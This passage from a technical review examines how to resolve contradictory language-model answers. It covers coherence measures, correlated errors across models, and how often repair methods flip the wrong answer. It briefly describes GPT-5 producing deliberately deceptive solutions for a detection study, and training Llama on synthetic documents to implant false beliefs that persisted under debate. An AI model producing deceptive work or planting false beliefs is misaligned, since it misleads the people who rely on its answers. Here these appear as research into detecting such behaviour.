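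Pham and Tran's system first has the model write down what it knows. Trained components then estimate the probability that each candidate answer is right, and the system adjusts the probability of the document's answer for π, the share of documents that are right. Suppose the system was trained on data in which 25% of the documents were right, and it gives the document's answer a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If 75% of the documents are right in the new setting, the odds that a document is right are nine times as high (3 to 1 instead of 1 to 3), so the odds of the document's answer rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. The system declines to answer if no candidate exceeds 50%.

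The researchers tested the system on questions that each came with a document that was right, wrong, missing a fact, or partly right and partly wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B, the system scored 45.3, against 29.4 for the best existing method. With Llama, it scored 35.0 against 27.5. On mixtures of right and wrong documents, it beat the best fixed method by up to 26 points and never did significantly worse.

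In those mixtures, however, the researchers set π to the true share. Anyone else would have to estimate it, most directly by checking a sample of documents. The method also needed labelled data for its trained components.

Simpler rules can match or beat the system. Its advantage disappeared as the share of correct documents approached 100%, where following the document is already the best choice. On another set of questions, where 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the system scored −29.1 with Llama, while a method that ignored the documents and often declined to answer scored −9.5. On questions about housing law, Qwen was wrong 60% of the time by itself, so its own knowledge was of little help. The system scored 2.0 with Qwen, while Qwen scored 11.4 by simply reading the document.

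Simple rules can also be enough for stored memories when a new record identifies the old one it replaces. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checks each old memory when an agent rejoins a team. The system had no consistent advantage over simpler policies when replacements were explicit. When later events undermined old memories without mentioning them, it was 18 to 28 percentage points more accurate than the best of those policies, but used about 2.3 times as much text.

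## Does coherence make a set of answers more likely to be true?

When neither dates nor sources can settle a conflict, most of the methods described so far keep the answers that fit together best. Philosophers have long argued about whether coherence is a good guide to truth. It works well when the answers come from sources that are each somewhat reliable and make mistakes independently. But one model's answers often share the same mistakes, and then a group of false answers that fit together can outweigh the true ones.

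Statements are *coherent* when they are consistent and also support each other. "Whales are mammals" and "whales feed their young milk" are coherent because each makes the other more likely. "Whales are mammals" and "Oslo is the capital of Norway" are consistent but not coherent, since neither supports the other.

### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, turned this idea into a problem a computer can solve. A program divides a set of statements into accepted and rejected ones. A *positive constraint* links two statements that fit together, for instance because one explains the other, and the program satisfies it by accepting both or rejecting both. A *negative constraint* links two statements that conflict, and the program satisfies it by accepting exactly one of them. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent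 division is the one whose satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

This is nearly the same problem that a weighted MaxSAT solver handles, since maximizing the weight of the satisfied constraints also minimizes the weight of the broken ones. The main difference is that each constraint here links only two statements. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that their account can't handle three statements that are inconsistent only together, such as Macaw's answers about sparrows. They also prove that if P and NP are different, as most computer scientists assume, no fast method can always find the best division. One approximate method is guaranteed to reach at least 87.8% of the greatest possible weight, but the statements it accepts may be quite different from those accepted in the best division.

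Constraints of this kind can't show which side of a conflict is true. Suppose "whales are mammals" fits with "whales feed their young milk", "whales are fish" fits with "whales have gills", and the statements about mammals and fish conflict. Accepting the first pair and rejecting the second satisfies all three constraints, but so does accepting the second and rejecting the first. Reversing every decision always leaves the score unchanged, because each constraint depends only on whether its two statements are accepted or rejected together, and reversing both doesn't change that.

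Something outside the constraints has to break the tie. Thagard and Verbeurgt give priority to the results of observation, although a program may still reject an observation that fits badly with everything else. If someone has seen a whale nursing its calf, "whales feed their young milk" gets extra weight, and the program accepts the answers that treat whales as mammals. Thagard and Verbeurgt reason that the world partly causes observations, so theories that fit the observations have some connection with the world too. Systems such as BeliefBank use the model's confidence in each answer instead of observation, so any link to the truth depends on how reliable that confidence is.

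### The argument from independent witnesses

The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic argument for trusting coherence in 1946. If several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story is probably true, because there are so many possible false stories that the witnesses would be unlikely to pick the same one by chance.

Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. Each witness identifies the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If two witnesses name John, the calculation is:

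P(John did it) = 0.3² / (0.3² + 9 × (0.7/9)²) = 0.090 / 0.144 ≈ 62%

Each witness is wrong more often than right, yet together they make John the likely culprit. The table compares them with witnesses who only guess and with witnesses who all repeat what the first one said:

| Witnesses naming John | Independent, each right 30% of the time | Independent, but only guessing | All repeating the first witness |
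|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 62% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 86% | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 96% | 10% | 30% |

Lewis recognised that agreement between witnesses is not evidence if none of them has any credibility alone. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that agreement counts as long as the witnesses are independent. The mathematics supports Lewis, according to Erik Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If each report leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, and the reports depend only on whether the claim is true, then all of them together also leave it unchanged. Coherence can therefore strengthen existing credibility but can't create it. BonJour later moved away from his 1985 position.

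### Why coherence alone cannot rank sets of answers

The witness argument concerns people who say the same thing. For sets of different statements, we need a measure of how well they fit together, and philosophers have proposed many. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the statements are true by the product of their separate probabilities. If two witnesses both accuse John, one of ten suspects, the result is 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10. If both say only that John, Paul or Mary did it, the result is 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.3) = 3.3. David Glass and Olsson proposed a measure that instead divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. It gives 1 in both cases, because the witnesses agree completely.

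Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of this kind can always give the more probable set the higher score. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, set out the assumptions:

- The sources are equally reliable, and each report depends only on whether the reported statement is true.
- Coherence depends only on the probabilities of the statements, regardless of who reports them.
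- Any two sets of statements can be ranked by coherence.

They then compare two sets of three statements. Before anyone reports anything, both sets have a 5% chance of being entirely true:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| **Chance that all are true after reports from good sources** | 61% | **65%** |
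| **Chance that all are true after reports from poor sources** | **17%** | 15% |

The good sources are ten times as likely to report a statement if it is true as if it is false, and the poor ones only twice as likely. If x is 1/10 for the good sources and 1/2 for the poor ones, the chance that all three statements are true is:

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Here a₀ is the original chance that no statement is false, a₁ the chance that exactly one is, and so on. Good sources rarely make two mistakes at once, so Set 2 is more likely to be true because it is less likely to contain a single false statement. Poor sources often make two mistakes, so Set 1 is more likely to be true because it is much less likely to contain exactly two false statements. A measure that ranks Set 1 higher is therefore wrong for good sources, one that ranks Set 2 higher is wrong for poor sources, and one that ranks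 them equally is wrong for both.

Olsson reached a similar conclusion in 2005 with just two witnesses who say the same thing. He let the original probability of their claim vary and treated their reliability as uncertain, so that agreement could also make them seem more reliable. Suppose each witness either saw the culprit or names a suspect at random, and both name John:

| Chance that each witness saw the culprit | John guilty, two suspects | John guilty, ten suspects |
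|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | **93%** |
| 10% | **60%** | 33% |

With ten suspects, agreement is more striking, but John also starts with a lower chance of being guilty. Which effect is larger depends on the witnesses. Shogenji's measure always gives the higher score to agreement among ten suspects, which is wrong in the second row. The Glass–Olsson measure avoids this mistake only because it gives both cases the same score. Olsson's proof covers every measure that distinguishes between such cases. Huemer (2006) concludes in a review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence* that greater coherence doesn't generally imply a greater likelihood of truth, even when everything else is equal.

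These results count against choosing between sets by a consistency score alone, because such a score ignores reliability. They don't rule out using a MaxSAT solver that uses confidences, since it takes the reliability of each answer into account. Both proofs also assume that the sources err independently, which is a more favourable situation than one model's answers usually provide.

### The defence of a weaker link

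Many philosophers accept the proofs but still see coherence as useful evidence. *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification* (Angere 2007) argues that coherence can indicate probability without being infallible. According to the encyclopedia, the more coherent set in Angere's computer simulations was usually also more probable under almost all established coherence measures. William Roche proved that learning a set is coherent raises the probability of each of its members, though perhaps only slightly.

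Others reject one of the assumptions. Bovens and Hartmann themselves would give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked by coherence, because statements can support each other in some ways and undermine each other in others. Michael Huemer questions the usual mathematical definition of independence. Some critics want to hold more factors equal before comparing two sets. According to the encyclopedia, whose author has a stake in the debate, this could make the link to truth hold by definition.

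An experiment by Qiu and colleagues also offers some support. They had GPT-5 write both honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics questions. A tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, then scored them. When it judged the solutions directly, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much more probable the solutions in a group were together than separately, which amounts to the logarithm of Shogenji's measure.

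Qiu and colleagues suggest that a deceptive argument has to leave out truths that would expose it, so it fits badly with other work on the same topic. But GPT-5 wrote these errors on request, and errors that all follow from one sincere misconception might fit together very well. The researchers expect pretraining to make most coherent falsehoods improbable, but leave open whether this is enough to identify the truth.

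### How one mistake spreads

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, deliberately created such misconceptions. In one case they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents consistent with the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested the model on tasks that didn't mention the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Across 24 false claims, models trained this way often gave answers that fitted the claim. Most of the beliefs survived a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out the contradictions they caused, though the most absurd ones were more fragile.

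The documents also described the consequences of each false claim, so the training partly taught the models to apply the claim in related answers. A misconception that a model picks up from ordinary text may affect fewer answers. Still, the experiment shows that many apparently separate answers can come from one mistake.

Errors on unrelated questions may have much less in common. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they would if the questions required the same knowledge and some models lacked it. Apart from general ability, the clearest pattern came from models preferring certain answer letters. After Ali corrected for that, only a marginal pattern remained, and it depended on a few models. But the 500 questions came from a broad general test, and the method could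 easily miss a weaker pattern. A solver works with closely related answers, which are more likely to share a mistake.

### Six embassies in the wrong city

Suppose a model wrongly associates Australia's government with Sydney. It places the American, Chinese, French, German, Italian and Japanese embassies there, each with confidence 0.7. It correctly places parliament and the High Court in Canberra, each with confidence 0.9. A hard rule requires all eight institutions to be in the same city, so the solver must reject either the six embassy answers or the other two.

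| | Log-odds of each answer | Total if errors are independent | If the six share one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six false answers (Sydney) | 0.85 | **5.08** | 0.85 |
| Two true answers (Canberra) | 2.20 | 4.39 | **4.39** |

Adding the log-odds gives Sydney the higher total, so the solver rejects both true answers. Taken at face value, the totals make Sydney about twice as probable as Canberra. But the embassy answers are like six witnesses repeating what one person told them. If together they count as only one answer, Canberra is about 35 times as probable as Sydney. The two true answers may also share a source. If so, they should count only once too, but Canberra's total would still be higher, at 2.20 to Sydney's 0.85.

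Asking more questions makes this problem worse. With five embassies, the false answers would total 4.24 and lose, but with the sixth they win, and any others that the model places in Sydney would strengthen the wrong conclusion. Unlike most of Macaw's false answers in BeliefBank, these support one another. Their combined weight is misleading in the same way as that of the weak rules that led to the conclusion that a rat was a cat.

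### Discounting answers that share a source

One remedy is to count linked answers as fewer than they are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent answers n linked ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if a mistake in one answer tells us nothing about the others, and 1 if they are always wrong together. With ρ at 0.5, six answers are worth 1.7. We can use this to shrink the totals for both cities:

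| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Six false answers | Two true answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5.08** | 4.39 |
| 0.1 | 3.39 | **3.99** |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | **2.93** |
| 1 | 0.85 | **2.20** |

Any correlation above about 0.04 reverses the result. The correction is rough, because the formula describes how much independent information an average contains and doesn't give the exact probability of each city.

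Estimating ρ requires questions with known answers. An average ρ over many topics can mislead, since it may be close to zero even though the six embassy answers share a single mistake. The solver also needs to know which answers depend on the same belief, which a plain list of answers doesn't show. Too much discounting is also harmful. If the six answers were true and the model had learned each separately, counting them as one would let two false answers at 0.9 outweigh them.

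*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested a similar discount on panels of language models that judged which of two responses was better. Its method, CorrFilter, gives less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same mistakes. CorrFilter worked best when most judges shared the same errors. When a smaller group had its own blind spot, counting only support from outside that group worked better. The researchers therefore recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the method. On eight other datasets, this selection step chose an ordinary majority vote every time, so the practical benefit of discounting is still uncertain.

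Discounting also can't supply missing evidence. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to classify pairs of sentences, and found that the models' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. A simulation with independent errors predicted that the majority vote would be right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72% of the time. Established methods of reweighting the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when they used the correct answers.

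### Asking differently trained models

Another model can add new evidence if it doesn't share the first model's mistake. Suppose a second model places the American embassy in Canberra with confidence 0.7. If its errors are independent of the first model's, this adds 0.85 to the true side, raising its total to 5.24, against 5.08 for the false side, even without discounting. If the second model has the same misconception, it will probably say Sydney and make the wrong answer look stronger.

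Models from different developers are somewhat more independent, but far from fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they shared a developer or an architecture, and also when they were more accurate. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel of 21 judges was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge.

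Majority voting can do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Even the strongest models can share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models was just 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9 and raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%,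 but the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%. Anyone choosing a second model therefore needs to know how often it is right and whether its errors differ from the first model's. Measuring either requires questions with known answers.

An outside source can help even without an estimate of how the model's errors are linked. Suppose a document that is 99% reliable gives the American embassy's address in Canberra, and its errors are independent of the model's. It adds 4.60 to the true side, which then totals 8.99 against 5.08. One piece of evidence from outside the set can be enough to choose between two coherent groups, as with the observation of a nursing whale.

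## How often do these methods blame the right answer?

Researchers usually judge a repair method by how consistent and accurate the answers are afterwards. Neither score measures how often the answers it rejected were actually wrong. Mitchell and colleagues published a count for ConCoRD, and about seven in ten of its flips were right. For the other main systems, we have to infer this share from the scores, which are usually compatible with a wide range of values.

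### From accuracy back to blame

Suppose a solver flips a share f of a model's yes-or-no answers, and a share b of those flips hits answers that were wrong. Then fb of all the answers go from wrong to right, and f(1 − b) go from right to wrong. Accuracy changes by the difference:

fb − f(1 − b) = f(2b − 1)

Suppose a solver flips 100 of 1,000 answers, and b, the share of flips that correct a wrong answer, is 0.5. It corrects 50 wrong answers and makes 50 right ones wrong, so accuracy doesn't change even if the flips remove every contradiction. Accuracy rises by four percentage points if b is 0.7 and falls by four if b is 0.3.

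When one of three conflicting answers is false, blaming one at random is right a third of the time. A method that is right 45% of the time beats chance, but it still makes the answers less accurate because it falls below the break-even point of 0.5.

A change in accuracy doesn't reveal b unless we also know f. A gain of five points could come from flipping 5% of the answers and always being right, or from flipping half of them and being right 55% of the time. ConCoRD's counts settle the matter for three tests:

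| Questions and model | Number of questions | Right flips | Wrong flips | b | Net share of answers improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and plants, Macaw-3B | 12,636 | 723 | 277 | 72% | 3.5% | 7.6 (F1) |
| Images, LXMERT | 6,751 | 576 | 238 | 71% | 5.0% | 5.0 (accuracy) |
| Natural Questions, T5-3B | 2,713 | 168 | 69 | 71% | 3.6% | 1.9 (word-overlap F1) |

For images, the formula reproduces the published gain. Without the counts, we could have inferred from the accuracy scores only that b was between 54% and 100%, since LXMERT had a limited number of wrong answers to correct.

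### What F1 and multiple-choice scores hide

The other two rows show that F1 can rise by much more or much less than the share of answers improved. On the animal and plant questions, F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers, which are the majority, so the same corrections produce a larger gain. On Natural Questions, F1 gives partial credit for shared words, so an improved answer may raise the score only a little.

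F1 also hides wrong flips. For every 100 true statements in BeliefBank, Macaw rejected about 2 and also accepted about 83 false ones. The solver raised F1 to about 86, which it could have done in very different ways:

| What the solver might have done | True statements still rejected | False statements still accepted | Right flips | Wrong flips | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made no wrong flips | 2 | 30 | 53 | 0 | 100% |
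| Rejected some true statements | 15 | 13 | 70 | 13 | 84% |
| Corrected every old error but accepted new falsehoods | 0 | 33 | 85 | 33 | 72% |

The last row is the worst case consistent with the scores, so b was at least about 72% in BeliefBank. That is a good result, although the partly rule-based answer key may inflate it.

On multiple-choice questions, a program can also correctly reject a wrong answer without improving its score. If it rejects Canberra as Australia's first capital but chooses Sydney instead, it still scores zero. For REFLEX, Kassner and colleagues gave partial credit when the system accepted several options including the right one, and 1/k of a point when it accepted none of k options. Dropping a wrong answer on a four-option question without choosing another earns a quarter of a point. The score also covers only the answer options, while an average belief graph has about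 350 statements, so most wrong flips inside the graph never affect the score.

### The published gains side by side

These are the main results for methods that repair answers without retraining the model that gives them. For maieutic prompting, the starting point is GPT-3's direct answer.

| Method | Base model | Task | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank's solver | Macaw-Large | Animals and plants | 72.5 → 96.0 (+23.5) | F1 69.3 → 85.8 (+16.5) |
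| ConCoRD | Macaw-Large | Animals and plants | 83.5 → 92.0 (+8.5) | F1 83.1 → 91.4 (+8.3) |
| ConCoRD | Macaw-3B | Animals and plants | 87.1 → 94.7 (+7.6) | F1 85.5 → 93.1 (+7.6) |
| ConCoRD | LXMERT | Images | 36.0 → 40.9 (+4.9) | 65.6 → 70.6 (+5.0) |
| ConCoRD | ViLT | Images | 48.9 → 54.8 (+5.9) | 78.4 → 80.4 (+2.0) |
| Maieutic prompting | GPT-3 | Com2Sense | not reported | 58.1 → 72.5 (+14.4) |
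| Maieutic prompting | GPT-3 | CSQA 2.0 | not reported | 54.1 → 69.5 (+15.4) |
| Maieutic prompting | GPT-3 | CREAK | not reported | 60.3 → 85.2 (+24.9) |
| REFLEX | Entailer | EntailmentBank | 87.0 → 96.1 (+9.1) | 79.4 → 79.9 (+0.5) |
| REFLEX | Entailer | OBQA | 88.2 → 95.9 (+7.7) | 74.0 → 75.0 (+1.0) |
| REFLEX | Entailer | QuaRTz | 85.7 → 96.6 (+10.9) | 80.2 → 80.0 (−0.2) |
| Checking and repair | DeepSeek-R1 | Case files | 56 → 94 (+38) | 80 → 85 (+5) |
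| Checking and repair | Mixtral-8x22B | Case files | 46 → 88 (+42) | 74 → 79 (+5) |

The consistency column mixes three measures. For the animal and plant questions and for REFLEX, it is the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfy, but REFLEX's rules come from the model itself. For the case files, it is the share of question sets without a contradiction, so one conflict makes the whole set fail. For images, it is the share of question groups in which every answer is right, which requires an answer key.

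The starting points differ too, even for the same model. Macaw-Large begins with an F1 of 69.3 in BeliefBank and 83.1 in ConCoRD's tests, so BeliefBank's larger gain doesn't show that its solver is better. Salla and colleagues report two starting points for DeepSeek-R1 in one paper. It rises from 80% to 85% in their main tests, and from 68% to 71% in a lighter set of tests that covered more models.

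The choice of baseline matters as much as the starting point. When Salla and colleagues had models reason step by step before answering, without any solver, accuracy rose by three or four points. Checking and repair gave accuracy only one point higher than that for each of the five models. But it removed far more contradictions. For DeepSeek-R1, 94% of question sets were consistent after repair, compared with 60% after step-by-step reasoning.

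### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

The evidence is mixed on whether ConCoRD helps more accurate models less. On questions about images, the gain fell from 5.0 points for LXMERT to 2.0 for the more accurate ViLT. On the animal and plant questions, it fell only from 8.3 points for the smaller Macaw model to 7.6 for the larger, and for both, ConCoRD closed about half the gap to a perfect F1. On Natural Questions, the gains for the three sizes of T5 were 1.8, 1.4 and 1.9 points, with no trend.

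The case-file tests used newer models, and all five gained four or five points. But their starting accuracy ranged only from 74% to 80%, too narrow a range to show a trend. REFLEX's baseline was in the same range and gained almost nothing, so starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

Some shrinkage is unavoidable, because a model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five points. Even half of that would be hard to reach with ConCoRD's success rate. With b at 0.7, a gain of 2.5 points requires flipping about 6% of all answers and correcting 4.4 of every 5 errors. Many of those errors would have to show up in contradictions, but a strong model may repeat its remaining errors consistently.

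A gain can also shrink because b falls. The published flip counts cover only one model for each kind of question, so they can't show whether better models make blame harder to assign. None of the studies in the table tested a frontier model from 2026.

### How much labelled data did they use?

Several of these papers describe their methods as working without labels. Kassner and colleagues write that BeliefBank "does not have access to any labeled data besides the constraint rules". Jung and colleagues call maieutic prompting fully unsupervised, and the REFLEX paper calls its tests zero-shot. It's true that nobody retrained the base models for these tests, but the researchers did use known answers to choose the settings:

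| Method | What the researchers set using known answers | Questions used | Other labelled material |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | Two rule weights and a scaling factor | 1,072 facts | Rules that people checked for accuracy |
| ConCoRD | β and λ | 1,072 facts, 123,746 image questions and 1,576 Natural Questions | An entailment model and a statement converter, both trained on labelled examples |
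| Maieutic prompting | Tree size and other settings | Development sets of 402 to 2,544 questions | Six worked examples in the prompt and a trained entailment model |
| REFLEX | Nine settings | EntailmentBank's development set | A base model trained to answer and explain |

ConCoRD's statement converter was trained on half of the BeliefBank facts in the test, together with their correct answers. This probably did little to inflate the score, because during the test the converter turned every question into a statement as if the answer were "yes", so its output didn't indicate which answer was correct.

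QXR is different, since He and colleagues describe no settings fitted to known answers. But it needs no labels partly because it doesn't try to decide which claim is false.

BeliefBank and ConCoRD use known answers to set how much weight confidence gets against a rule or a link. That balance may not suit other questions, since the best value of β differed widely between ConCoRD's tests. REFLEX tests this more directly, because it was tuned once and kept the same settings for all three test sets. Its gain in consistency carried over to those sets, but most of its gain in accuracy did not.

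This is a serious problem where no labelled questions of similar difficulty exist, as with long-range forecasts or tasks beyond human experts. Researchers could tune a solver on easier questions, but they wouldn't know whether b stayed the same on the harder ones. Suppose the solver flips 10% of the answers in both sets, and b is 0.7 on the easy questions and 0.4 on the hard ones. The solver then raises accuracy by four points on the easy questions and lowers it by two on the hard ones, yet the consistency score could be equally high on both.

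If people can check some of the hard answers, they should start with the flipped ones, since a random sample of those is enough to estimate b. With 100 flips, an estimate of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points, small enough to tell a helpful solver from one that only breaks even.

### A direct test of blame

A better test would measure how often a method rejects the false answer. Researchers could ask a model many linked questions with known answers and collect the minimal conflicts that contain exactly one false answer. Rejecting any answer in such a conflict makes the rest consistent, so researchers would need the known answers to check whether the method rejected the false one.

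The method would score a point only for rejecting the false answer and keeping the others. Deleting everything would earn nothing, and the researchers would report separately how often the method declined to choose. They would compare it with three simple baselines:

- **Chance** is right half the time for a pair and a third of the time for three answers.
- **Confidence** rejects the answer in which the model is least confident.
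- **Majority voting** asks each question again, perhaps 20 times, and rejects the answer with the least agreement.

It would help to report separately the conflicts in which the model is more confident in the false answer. The confidence baseline always fails on these, so they show what a solver adds. With invented results for 200 pairs, the comparison might look like this:

| Method | False answer has lower confidence (120 pairs) | False answer has higher confidence (80 pairs) | Total |
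|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Confidence | 120 | 0 | 60% |
| Solver | 110 | 30 | 70% |

The solver here gets 30 pairs right that confidence gets wrong, and loses 10 that confidence gets right.

The false answers should also have no telltale features. If they usually came last or contained a negation, a method could do well just by rejecting the last or the negated answer. The researchers would also need to choose any settings using different subjects from the ones they test the methods on.

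Researchers could run a partial version of this test on the VitaminC collections from QXR's tests by counting how often a method deletes the refuted claim from a contradictory pair, with chance at 50%. But these claims come from Wikipedia edits, so the test wouldn't show how well a method handles a model's own misconceptions.

### Benchmarks that come close

Several benchmarks from 2026 contain parts of such a test. *RankJudge* (2026) generates conversations with known flaws to test models as judges. In one type of flaw, an assistant subtly contradicts its own earlier statement, for instance by changing "primary factor" to "one of several factors". The false statement is known, but it is always the later one, so a judge could be right every time by always blaming the later turn.

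*DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents on documents that include one false summary. Each question has a single correct answer, which the agent can reach through two different combinations of truthful records. This is similar to choosing among contradictory answers when one is known to be false, except that the contradiction is between documents rather than the model's own answers. An agent may reject the false summary and still fail to find the correct answer, so a wrong final answer doesn't prove that it blamed the wrong source.

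*FutureBench* (2026) writes three passages for each question: one that supports the right answer, one that supports a planted wrong answer and one that supports neither. It measures whether a model adopts the planted answer. The passages have similar lengths and the same news style, so the false one is harder to spot by its appearance. A test that directly measures how often a method blames the right answer would need the same precaution.

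Other benchmarks reward noticing a conflict without resolving it. *ConflictScore* (2026) includes a task in which a system decides whether at least one document supports a claim and at least one contradicts it. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* counts "indeterminate" as the correct response to inconsistent premises, although its prompt contains no instruction to use that label for contradictions.

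Choosing which answer to blame also resembles choosing the best explanation for some evidence. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 27 datasets that require this kind of choice. In one task, models had to name the group behind a cyberattack as evidence arrived over four to six turns, and they rarely revised their first guess. The benchmark records contradictions that a model leaves unresolved in its written reasoning, but not which of the conflicting statements was false.

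*Prove What You Can* (2026) gives a rare count of revisions that went wrong. Its program translates logic puzzles into formulas and revises some verdicts on whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. Of the 378 revised verdicts, 326 (86%) were right. But in 28 of the correct ones, the translated premises contradicted each other, so the program could have proved anything. It answered "true" because it tried to prove each conclusion before its negation, and "true" happened to be correct. Contradictory premises also caused 41 of the 52 wrong verdicts.

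If the program refused to revise a verdict when the premises are contradictory, 96.4% of its remaining revisions would be right on ProverQA, the test where most of these cases occurred. But its overall accuracy there would fall by 1.5 points, because it would lose 27 answers that it had got right by luck.
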